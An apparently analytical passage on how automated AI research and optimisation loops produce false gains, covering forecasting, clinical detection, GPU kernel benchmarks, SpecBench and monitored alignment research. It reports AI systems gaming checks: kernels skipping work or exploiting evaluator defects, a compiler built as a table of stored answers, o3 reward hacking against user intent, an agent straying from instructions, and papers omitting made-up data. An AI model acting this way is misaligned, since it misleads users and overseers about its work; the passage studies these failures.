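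Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, ran three independent searches totalling 661 experiments. It could edit one file, and a fixed evaluator calculated the RMSE over 65 quarters from late 2000 to 2016. At each date the evaluator gave the program only earlier data. After the searches ended, Shin assembled another 36 quarters, from 2017 to 2025, and scored the final programs on them. The table gives each program's error divided by that of the simple average, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

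| Search | Experiments | Search sample, 2000–2016 | Later data, 2017–2025 | Later data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three methods looked better during the search than afterwards, and the third ended up worse than the simple average. Runs 1 and 2 each kept about 39% of their improvement. Two averaging rules that economists had published for the same data kept 31% and 57% of theirs, so the runs did not do obviously worse than people do.

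The later sample is too short for firm conclusions. None of the three methods differed significantly from the simple average, and Run 3's result depends on data preparation. When Shin rebuilt the whole dataset from current sources, Run 3's ratio on the later data fell from 1.089 to 0.962, although it remained above 1 when 2020 was excluded.

Run 3's last major addition was a blend with a second forecasting method. Two earlier, simpler versions without the blend had ratios of about 0.87 on the search sample, and 1.005 and 1.020 on the later data. The blend therefore improved the score available to the loop but made the later forecasts worse, as in ordinary overfitting.

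Strange-looking code was not a reliable sign of overfitting. Run 1's final program weights each forecaster by recent accuracy raised to the 14th power, which the agent chose after trying powers from 2 to 20. This program did better on the later data than the agent's simpler versions.

Most of Run 2's advantage came from a correction that subtracts 80% of the latest forecasting error. Without it, the ratio on the later data was 0.990 instead of 0.811. The correction is plausible because annual growth rates in neighbouring quarters cover periods that overlap by nine months, so errors tend to persist. But the evaluator treats the previous quarter's growth as already known. In practice, GDP figures arrive weeks after a quarter ends and are then revised, so the correction might help less. Testing on the later data could not reveal this problem, because the evaluator treated growth the same way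 there.

The log also shows that the agent strayed from the assigned problem. It was told to find a way of setting two parameters in peLASSO, an existing method that drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the others towards equality. The instructions prohibited combining peLASSO with other methods, though they also encouraged "more radical approaches" if the agent ran out of ideas. Run 2 largely abandoned peLASSO and produced the best forecasts, while Run 3 stayed closest to it and produced the worst. An evaluator that measures only forecasting error cannot enforce such a restriction. Shin's design can show when a gain fades and when a search strays from its instructions, but not whether the agent knew that a gain was specific to the sample.

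The later data may not have been hidden from the model. They were not in the agent's folder, but Opus 4.6 may have learned about the economy of those years during its training.

### Choosing results after seeing the test

The researchers in these studies did not use the hidden score to choose a winner. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two systems that lack this separation, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both systems plan experiments, run them and write up the results as a paper. They use a language model to compare candidate experiments, and that model has access to the test results.

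To find out whether test scores affect the choice, Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects from each system and took five candidates from each project, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then made a second version with the test scores reversed but the training and validation scores unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both versions.

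| System and candidate | Chosen with real test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst on validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best on validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst on validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The experiment changed only the test scores, so it shows convincingly that they influence the choice. It does not measure how much this inflates the published results. Picking the best of five equally good candidates would overstate accuracy by up to about 0.6 percentage points with 10,000 test examples, and by up to nearly six points with 100.

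This bias does not require an agent to recognise any shortcut. The systems' designers gave the test results to the model that makes the choice, and it used them. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues checked for deliberate peeking by secretly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method that had not seen those labels could not be expected to score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Across 20 runs of each system, they found no case of training on the test data.

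Four runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% or more after the system replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Some of the finished papers did not mention the replacement. A reader who saw only the score might wrongly suspect a leak.

The two systems also made careless choices that could be mistaken for cheating. Agent Laboratory usually picked the first four datasets on the list it received. When the researchers gave it two equally valid measures of accuracy, their order also affected which ones it reported, and it did not consistently favour the more flattering one. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets, but only when the list included the best previous scores. Easy datasets then made up 47.1% of its choices, compared with 18.0% without those scores.

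Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect such problems in finished projects, half of which had the problem. They had inserted some of the faults themselves. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is no better than chance. When also given the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the problem.

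## Clinical symptom detection: an average that hides what got worse

Agents' gains on modelling tasks often shrank or vanished on new data. An average can mislead even when it holds up on new data, because small improvements on common cases can outweigh a complete failure on rare ones. Medicine offers clear examples, since most patients tested for a condition don't have it.

### Thirty notes in a thousand

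Suppose a hospital wants a program that finds a symptom in doctors' notes, and 30 of every 1,000 notes show it. A program that always answers "no" is right about the other 970, so it is 97% accurate but never finds the symptom. A detector that finds 24 of the 30 and raises 50 false alarms is right about 24 notes with the symptom and 920 without it, so it is 94.4% accurate. A development loop that selects for accuracy would keep the program that always answers "no" because its score is higher.

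*Sensitivity* is the share of notes with the symptom that a program flags, and *specificity* is the share of notes without it that the program correctly leaves alone. The detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 94.8%, while the program that always answers "no" has 0% and 100%. As Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, point out, accuracy is an average of these two rates, weighted by the symptom's *prevalence*, the share of notes that show it:

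accuracy = 0.03 × sensitivity + 0.97 × specificity

At this prevalence, one point of specificity adds as much to accuracy as 32 points of sensitivity. A detector can beat always answering "no" only if its correct detections outnumber its false alarms.

A loop can also get there gradually. Suppose a change to the detector removes ten false alarms but loses five of the cases it used to find. Accuracy rises by half a point, so the loop keeps the change. After about five such changes, the program flags nothing, and its accuracy has risen from 94.4% to 97.0%. Testing on another 1,000 notes from the same hospital would confirm the gain. Of the four sources of a false gain, this is closest to mismatched conditions, because the score weights each kind of note by how common it is, whereas the hospital cares about the harm each kind of mistake does.

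### A loop that revises its own instructions

The Clinical Augmented Intelligence Group (CLAI) at Massachusetts General Hospital studied a loop for this task using its program, Pythia. Pythia starts from a single term such as "brain fog", and its agents repeatedly revise the prompt that tells a language model how to recognise the symptom in a clinical note. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia on shortness of breath (present in 23% of patients), chest pain (12%) and brain fog after Covid (3%).

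Further revision often made the prompts worse. Sensitivity on the validation notes swung between 1.0 and 0.0 from one iteration to the next. Only the brain fog prompt collapsed completely, with a version that was 95% accurate but detected no cases. At 3% prevalence, always answering "no" would have been 97% accurate, so this version must also have wrongly flagged about 2% of the notes.

CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the group's own summary, suggests that the system boosted its scores by becoming more conservative until it detected nothing. That would match the accuracy example, but the paper describes a different loop. Pythia was steered by thresholds for sensitivity and specificity and by the F1 score:

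F1 = 2 × cases found / (2 × cases found + false alarms + missed cases)

A program that finds no cases has an F1 of zero, so the collapsed version had no advantage in the loop. Anyone who read only the accuracy would have missed the collapse, although accuracy did not cause it here.

Cagan and colleagues attribute the swings to the shortage of positive examples. When few notes show the symptom, a small change in the prompt can alter sensitivity drastically while barely affecting accuracy. This is plausible, but their claim that the instability grows as prevalence falls rests on only three symptoms, and the drops in F1 do not follow the order of prevalence. Brain fog is also harder to recognise because patients describe it in many different ways and doctors have no standard test for it.

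They tried two remedies. A *guiding agent* watched for stagnation and redirected the revisions, which made overfitting to the development notes worse. A *selector agent* chose, at the end, the iteration with the best F1 on the development notes, which prevented the collapse. Cagan and colleagues conclude that selecting afterwards is safer than intervening. But the acceptance rule in the seven-line loop already keeps the best version so far, so the result mainly shows the danger of a loop that can replace a good version with a worse one.

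For all three symptoms the selector chose iteration 1, so the later rounds contributed nothing to the final prompts. Measured by F1, those prompts did 7% better than expert-compiled word lists on chest pain, 331% better on brain fog, and 5% worse on shortness of breath. The 331% gain is over a weak baseline, since the brain fog list flagged every note, which at 3% prevalence gives an F1 of about 0.058. Pythia reached 0.25, roughly what a program would score if it found 15 of 30 cases and raised 75 false alarms.

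A prompt from another iteration would have scored 0.44 on brain fog, much better than the one selected. But identifying it would have required the validation scores, and choosing by those scores would bring back selection bias. The notes also came from a single institution, so the prompts may suit the way its doctors write.

### Balanced accuracy

*Balanced accuracy* is the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, so the rare notes count as much as the common ones. It repairs the original choice easily:

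| Program | Cases found, of 30 | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 97.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Original detector | 24 | 50 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 0.46 |
| Eager detector | 27 | 140 | 85.7% | 87.8% | 0.27 |
| Always "yes" | 30 | 970 | 3.0% | 50.0% | 0.06 |

A loop might next choose the eager detector, which finds three more cases but raises 90 more false alarms. This improves balanced accuracy, in which one more case is worth about 32 false alarms. The hospital's staff would then have to read 167 flagged notes to find 27 cases, instead of 74 notes to find 24. That may be a good trade if a missed case is very dangerous, but the formula sets the exchange rate without the hospital's input. *Precision*, the share of flagged notes that really show the symptom, falls from 32% to 16%, and balanced accuracy does not reflect this drop. *Understanding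 metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists this among the metric's weaknesses, along with its inability to give some mistakes more weight than others.

The original detector scores higher on F1 because F1 counts false alarms directly. But F1 leaves out correct "no" answers, and it gives false alarms and missed symptoms equal weight, which may not be the trade-off the hospital wants.

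Giving rare cases more weight also makes the score noisier. With 30 positive notes, a sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of 7.3 points, so balanced accuracy has a standard error of about 3.7 points, compared with 0.7 for plain accuracy. If the loop picks the best of ten equally good detectors with independent errors, the selected detector's balanced accuracy will be about five points too high. The recitation study, where one answer on two rare recordings moved the score by half a point, was an extreme case of the same problem. Collecting more positive notes would reduce the noise, but adding thousands of negative ones would hardly help.

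### Setting a minimum for each group

A hospital could instead require a sensitivity of at least 80% and let the loop maximise accuracy among the programs that pass. This rules out a program that always answers "no", but the minimum does not reward sensitivity above 80%. A detector that finds 29 of the 30 cases with 60 false alarms is 93.9% accurate, so the loop would replace it with the one that finds 24 and is 94.4% accurate.

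The loop can also pass the minimum by luck. A detector whose true sensitivity is 70% has about a 16% chance of finding at least 24 of 30 cases. Among ten such detectors with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is over 80%. A stricter threshold would reject more of them, but also some detectors that meet the requirement.

Setting minimums for listed groups doesn't protect the groups nobody listed, so a loop can meet every minimum while getting worse for one of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important types of case that developers had not labelled separately. Records of age, sex or hospital don't always identify these cases, because, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes, the failures that matter clinically may not correspond to the information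 developers have.

### Reporting the parts

Separate figures for sensitivity, specificity and precision would let a doctor see at once that always answering "no" is useless. But they change what the loop keeps only if the acceptance rule or a person acts on them. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent that received several metrics and an explanation of why each one mattered. This helped the human researcher limit gaming, but the loop still had a single target, which the agent never questioned, so the loop could not run without human supervision.

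*TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making agents' decisions auditable, recommends combining the two approaches. Candidates must first meet hard requirements, and those that do are ranked by a combined score. Anyone reporting that score must include its components and a list of failed requirements. This order is sensible, but the people who choose the requirements and weights still decide what is allowed to get worse.

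Even a complete set of rates can hide changes in individual answers. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) studied a loop in which GPT-5 revised the prompts of two smaller models. They counted wrong answers that became right (*recoveries*), right answers that became wrong (*regressions*), and the sum of the two (*churn*). On a test of 49 legal questions about hearsay evidence, the revised prompt for GPT-4o-mini fixed eight answers and broke nine, so the number of correct answers fell by only one although 17 answers had changed. In five of their nine comparisons, churn was at least five times the net change.

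These counts show which questions to inspect, though some answers might have changed by chance even if the prompt had stayed the same. Churn would also make a poor target, because a loop could reduce it to zero by never changing the prompt. When Mitra and Mahmud showed the optimiser which answers its last revision had fixed or broken, churn on the examples used for revision fell by about 40%, but test accuracy did not improve.

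### A fire model that fails in the boreal forest

An average can also hide results for particular places. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent improve the part of the Ecosystem Demography model that predicts how much land burns. The model simulates the world's vegetation. The agent, Hermes running on GPT-5.5, searched for a better formula using inputs such as dryness, rainfall, temperature and plant growth. It was not allowed to write special rules for named regions, use latitude or longitude, or build a lookup table for each location.

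The original model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. An obvious repair is to lower the predictions wherever certain conditions hold, but this can also lower them in boreal forests, which really do burn. In the clearest run, the agent produced two versions of the same idea, one more aggressive than the other:

| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
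| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

Suppose the global score were a plain average over 20 equal regions, two of them boreal. The aggressive version loses 0.082 more than the gentler one in each boreal region, but a gain of about 0.01 in each of the other 18 would hide that loss and put it 0.0007 ahead overall.

Srinivasan and Paragiri call this an *inversion* because the worse candidate has the higher global score. That term is slightly too strong for this example, since they also say that a difference of 0.0007 is within the noise. The global score did not meaningfully distinguish the candidates, but a rule that accepts any increase would have chosen the aggressive one. A rule that ignored differences within the noise would have kept whichever candidate came first, so it would not have protected against choosing the aggressive one either.

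Their protocol replaces the score with an audit of each serious candidate. The audit records:

- where the candidate helps, where it harms and what it leaves unchanged;
- how each component of the score moved;
- which permitted input, such as dryness, separates the places it helped from the places it harmed, with a test of that explanation.

It then assigns the candidate a role: a score winner that fails the regional test, a defended candidate that passes both, a trade-off, an informative failure or a rejected shortcut. A separate program, not the agent, makes the final decision. It watches the run, waits for finished results and sends a summary to a language model acting as judge. It can reject a candidate that the agent would have accepted, or restart an agent that has stopped. In this run it rejected the aggressive version and accepted the gentler one.

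The program also made agents search for longer. In one run it blocked the agent from finishing and required it to try more combinations, although the search still ended with the original model. By contrast, adding a paragraph to the prompt that encouraged the agent to borrow ideas from other fields did not improve the final results.

Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that the decision has to come from outside because an agent optimising a score is poorly positioned to notice that the score is wrong. The experiment supports this only modestly. They present one clean case, not an average over many runs, and the judge used the same model as the agent, so the two may share blind spots. A fixed rule rejecting any candidate that lost more than 0.05 in a region would have led to the same choice without a judge. A judge would be more useful for mixed results, such as a small loss in one region and a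 large gain in another, but its verdict is also hardest to check in those cases.

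## GPU kernels and software tests: scores produced by incomplete checks

The fire model's global score was an accurate average that hid a regional loss. Other scores are inaccurate because the evaluator credits a program with work it has not done. Loops that write fast code are especially prone to this problem because their evaluators have to both check a program's answers and measure its running time.

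### How a kernel earns its score

A *kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and does one job in a neural network, such as multiplying two matrices. Engineers usually write kernels for Nvidia's processors in CUDA, the company's own programming system. Automating this work is attractive because good kernels save a lot of computing time but few people can write them.

KernelBench, the usual test, has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole networks. Each comes with a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. As *CudaForge* (2025) explains, a kernel is correct if it compiles and its outputs match the reference on every test case. A correct kernel then scores

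speed-up = running time of the reference / running time of the kernel

If the reference takes 4 milliseconds and the kernel takes 2, the speed-up is 2x. An error in either measurement can raise this number. The main processor sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting, so a badly placed timer may stop before the GPU has finished. If it records 0.04 milliseconds instead of 2, the speed-up becomes 100x. If the correctness check accepts wrong answers, a kernel can also raise its speed-up by skipping some or all of the calculation.

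Each missing answer in the complaint classifier's faulty script could raise the score by at most one message. A faulty kernel check puts no such limit on the error in the score, and a loop that keeps the fastest kernel will favour the one that skips the most work. This is close to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's harmful, long-tailed case.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists defects that its researchers have seen models exploit. Some kernels did no work but passed because the checker read memory that still held the reference's answer. Others ran where the timer did not measure them. Some programs contained a new kernel but never used it, or called an existing library instead. A program that calls a library may give correct answers at an accurately measured speed, but its score is not evidence of the ability to write kernels.

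Some tasks could also be solved without doing the intended computation. For example, some required a program to apply softmax, which turns a list of numbers into fractions that add up to 1, and then take the average. For a list of 1,000 numbers the answer is always 0.001, so a program that returns this constant is correct for every input and extremely fast. The speed-up is real, but it doesn't carry over to other tasks. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, removed 43 tasks when it filtered KernelBench for problems like this.

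Measurement errors can also hide progress. On an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the task for the simple ReLU operation took 0.013 milliseconds. Suppose 0.010 of that was the fixed time needed to start a kernel. Tripling the speed of the remaining work would cut the total only to 0.011 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.18x. The Stanford researchers enlarged this task until it took 6.97 milliseconds, and aimed for between 1 and 15 milliseconds on all the simpler tasks.

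They also recommend comparing each result with what the hardware can physically do. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision in their example, so the calculation needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can happen at the same time and so doesn't raise the minimum. Any kernel that finishes in under 0.138 milliseconds has not done the calculation as specified. This check catches only large errors. For example, if the reference took 0.4 milliseconds, a false speed-up of 2.8x would still pass.

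### Sakana AI's hundredfold speed-ups

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a development loop for writing kernels. Language models translated each PyTorch program into CUDA, then proposed new versions in batches of four. The loop tested and timed each version. Before the next batch, it showed the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest. It also kept an archive of good kernels as examples for other tasks.

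*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as the PyTorch reference on 186 of the 250 tasks. Their median speed-up was 1.52x, and a few operations had speed-ups of 50x or more. The median across all 250 tasks was 1.34x. The company's announcement, quoted in Import AI (2025), described speed-ups as high as 10 to 100x.

A Twitter user called main_horse ran the kernels Sakana had published and found that the system had cheated. It had exploited a memory defect in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The researchers' revised report says this happened in "a small percentage of cases", while the company statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) says "a number of cases". Sakana made the evaluator stricter. According to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei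 Asia report, its chief executive, David Ha, said that preliminary results pointed to gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which would be 1.1x to 2x.

Lange and colleagues write that they had checked their best kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial or exploitative code. Those checks evidently missed some of the false results, and they should have suspected the largest speed-ups first. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside describes catching a similar problem more quickly. Over one weekend, the score of a model in training rose by 20% on a software-repair benchmark, enough to have put it first in the public ranking. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the researchers suspected a hack and soon found one.

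A few false results barely affect a median but can dominate an average. If 97 kernels have a true speed-up of 1.5x and three have a false one of 55x, the median is still 1.5x but the average is 3.1x. Sakana's follow-up study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), had almost exactly this problem. It ran a newer version of the loop on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x without the tasks that had exploitable flaws. Some of the false speed-ups were between 50x and 120x.

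The follow-up introduced a stricter test, robust-kbench, which varies the inputs and starting values and times each kernel in several ways. The best kernels still ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, so the method did produce real gains. However, some of these gains depended on the shape of the input. When it changed, kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while one for a more complex network block kept it. Testing only the original shape would not have revealed this, even with a perfect checker and timer.

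The original archive is still in use, and 17,481 of its roughly 30,600 kernels are labelled correct. Because that label could not be taken as proof, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), in a comparison on 59 tasks, had the fastest kernel labelled correct on each task reviewed. It rejected any kernel that gamed the test or only called PyTorch, and tried the next fastest.

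### Faster alone, no faster in use

A kernel can pass a valid check and still fail to speed up the program that needs it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study by the code-agent company Weco AI, measured how often this happens on 43 KernelBench tasks. (Weco AI later reprinted it as an appendix to its larger study, SpecBench.) The agent saw only how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a full model and measured training speed.

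They also used ten problems from ALE-Bench, where an agent improves approximate methods for problems such as scheduling and packing. The visible score came from a limited set of test cases and the hidden score from the full set. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each ran for 100 steps per task, three times in each configuration. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the hidden score did not.

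By that count, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench were reward hacking. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Most of the real gains seem to have come early, while visible gains continued to appear in later steps.

No model was consistently the worst. Without countermeasures, Claude had the highest rate on KernelBench, at 84.0%, and the lowest on ALE-Bench, at 33.3%. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on KernelBench, at 70.5%, but the largest average difference between visible and real improvement.

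The reward hacking label covers more than exploits. Suppose an operation takes up 2% of a model's training time and a new kernel does it twice as fast. Total training time then falls by 1%. If timing noise has a standard deviation of 2%, nearly a third of such kernels will show no gain in the full model, and they will count as reward hacking in the study although they work as intended. Some of the kernels were undoubtedly flawed, and the researchers mention edits that disabled calculations needed for training or worked only for particular input shapes. But the 73.8% figure does not separate these from sound kernels for operations that take up little of the training time. On ALE-Bench, the label covers ordinary overfitting to the visible cases.

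### Asking the model to review its own run

The same study tested a low-overhead countermeasure called *retrospection*. At certain points, the model read the history of its run, including the code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If the answer was yes, the loop added that warning to later prompts. The table shows the hacking rate, averaged over the three models.

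| When the model reviewed its run | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| With 10% probability after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| With 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| With 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the four settings cut the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 points, and the other two did not help. It is hard to see why reviewing 15% of steps should help so much when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. Each KernelBench figure rests on 387 runs (43 tasks, three models, three runs each), so simple sampling noise does not easily explain the difference. But runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and picking the best of four settings after seeing the results favours a lucky one. The result needs repeating with the setting fixed in advance.

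Reviewing each new best score worked best on KernelBench and worst on ALE-Bench, so a team could not safely reuse a setting from one kind of task on another. The method also did not change the acceptance rule, just as an instruction not to hack does not, so the loop could still keep an exploit that the model had recognised.

### Thirty programs with two sets of tests

Tests for ordinary software check only correctness, but they can be incomplete in the same way. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programs to build, including a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines and an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests. A hidden set of tests measured how well the finished program worked.

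The visible tests check one feature at a time. In the database task, one test might select rows, another join two tables and another group the results. A hidden test combines these features in a single query, as a real user would. Zhao and colleagues call the gap between the two scores, measured as shares of tests passed, the *reward hacking gap*:

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source tool that the researchers ran with several models. Three search methods guided them. Linear search repeatedly revises the latest version, autoresearch keeps the best one so far, and AIDE explores a tree of versions, starting each new one from a promising predecessor.

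Agents generally passed almost all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was between 43 and 48 points under all three methods. Codex had its largest gap with autoresearch and OpenCode had its largest with AIDE, so no method consistently had a smaller gap.

The gap was also larger for longer programs. Its 90th percentile, the value that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. On that trend, it is about 50 points higher for the operating-system kernel than for the JSON parser. The R² was only 0.21, so length is a poor guide to the gap in any particular run.

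Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways features can interact, which grows much faster than the number of tests. Their figures support this. The nine shortest tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code and the eight longest average 54 for 45,600 lines, so the large programs had about one ninth as many visible tests per line. This difference alone could produce the whole trend, even if agents were no more inclined to take shortcuts on large projects.

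When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Their explanation is that better tests help an agent that could already make the features work together but had no reason to try, and do little for an agent that could not.

### What a gap leaves undecided

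Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. They argue that an agent that followed the specification would pass both the visible and hidden tests, because the specification states every requirement and says that users will combine the features. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and the reference program passes both sets. An agent that passes only the visible tests has therefore not implemented the full specification.

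But the reference program shows only that a complete solution exists, not that an agent which falls short has taken a shortcut. Suppose an agent works honestly and each feature it writes behaves correctly 95% of the time, with failures independent of one another. It will pass 95% of the tests that use one feature, but only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of the tests that need ten features to work together. An honest agent can therefore show a 35-point gap between the two kinds of test.

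The same problem affects the finding that stronger models, as measured by MMLU, a general-knowledge test, have smaller gaps. When every model passes nearly all the visible tests, s_visible is close to 1 and the formula becomes

Δ ≈ 1 − s_hidden

The gap is then the share of hidden tests that the program fails. Stronger models have smaller gaps, which in effect means that they write better programs, but this is not evidence about their willingness to exploit a test.

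Longer searches did not close the gap either, and the worst gaps often grew, so more computing time does not make up for incomplete tests. A growing gap does not mean the programs were getting worse, though. A program that goes from passing 50% of visible tests and 45% of hidden ones to passing 100% and 75% has improved greatly, although its gap has grown from 5 points to 25. Conversely, some C compilers that did not work at all had gaps of zero.

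Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features worked separately but not together, or failed in unusual cases. In one database, the code for grouping results could not find columns that came from a joined table. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately hacking.

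Reward hacking does not require intent, so that concession does not settle the question. How the code reached the higher score matters more. Code that joins two tables correctly is part of a working database even if the rest is missing, so the visible score rose for a good reason, though it overstated how much was finished. That would not be true of code written only to satisfy the wording of one test. Either kind of code could produce a gap of 65 points.

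Zhao and colleagues tested Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision. Claude used the GCC torture suite, a well-known collection of compiler tests, and never saw SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures were programs with errors that the compiler should have rejected but accepted, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The 14.5-point gap therefore reflects a missing feature rather than gaming of the visible tests, since nobody had optimised the compiler against them. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless present it as reward hacking by a system under human guidance.

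The hidden score may also overstate the compiler's ability, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the torture suite, which the compiler already passed in full. It therefore passed only about 99 of the other 149, or 66%.

### The compiler that was a list of answers

SpecBench reports a clear case of gaming the tests. On the C compiler task, Codex produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the table because its visible score was higher.

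The drop in the hidden score shows that the program was not merely unfinished, which the gap between the two scores could not show alone. An unfinished program usually improves on both kinds of test as work continues, but here the visible score rose by 44 points while the hidden score fell from 43% to zero. The loop replaced a partly working compiler with code that could not compile any new program. Codex proposed the exploit, but the acceptance rule made it the final result.

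A single case cannot show how often this happens, and it is not a reason to treat the more numerous failures, which occur when features interact, as equally serious. It also does not support SpecBench's choice to test features in combination, because almost any new C program would have exposed the table. Reading the code would have exposed it too, since a long list of stored outputs is easy to distinguish from a compiler.

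### How often, and how knowingly

Counting exploits directly gives lower and more variable rates than counting gaps. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) examined runs of o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. It found reward hacking in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that includes speeding up a kernel, and in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. The model could generally see the scoring code in the RE-Bench tasks, which METR considered a likely reason for the difference.

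METR also asked o3 whether such behaviour was what the user intended, and it answered no ten times out of ten. The model could therefore tell, when asked, that the user would object. It may not have considered the user's wishes while it was working, since the question itself could have prompted the judgement. Still, a lack of understanding does not explain these hacks well, and explaining the task more clearly may not be enough to prevent them.

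*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* reports a smaller set of tests, including a version of a RE-Bench task. In these tests, too, o3 hacked far more than the four other models, often after being told not to. Claude Opus 4 hacked less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models are not always worse. The tests used one model with a single prompt as the judge, and small changes to the set-up changed the results considerably.

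Zhao and colleagues' review of the field cites a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Even the higher figure is well below the rate in *BAITBENCH*, where most tasks contained a planted shortcut. These rates depend on which exploits the tasks allow, so none of them gives a general rate for coding agents.

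Monitoring catches only some hacks. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Deshpande and others, who collected 517 records of agents at work, covering 54 kinds of hack. GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the hacks. A loop that relied on such a judge would still accept the other hacks if their scores were high enough, and later changes would build on them.

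## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: a loop with held-out benchmarks and monitoring

Hidden tests and monitors each miss some false gains, so a cautious loop might use both. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built such a loop in work with Anthropic and described it in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Its agents do alignment research, which here means finding ways to train a language model out of bad behaviours such as lying or flattering the user. False gains could be especially harmful in this field, because they might lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

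### From proposal to score

The study covers ten of these habits, which it calls alignment failures. For each one, the researchers chose a small open model, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve. The loop then works as follows:

1. Four agents search the literature and write a shared survey of existing methods.
2. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel. Each one reads the survey and the results so far, chooses a training method and describes it in a short paper before it has any results.
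3. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, reads the agent's code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or trains on text written by the agent or a larger model. Another monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes.
4. The approved program trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model. The result goes on a leaderboard that all five agents can read, and the agent proposes its next method.

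A run lasts up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

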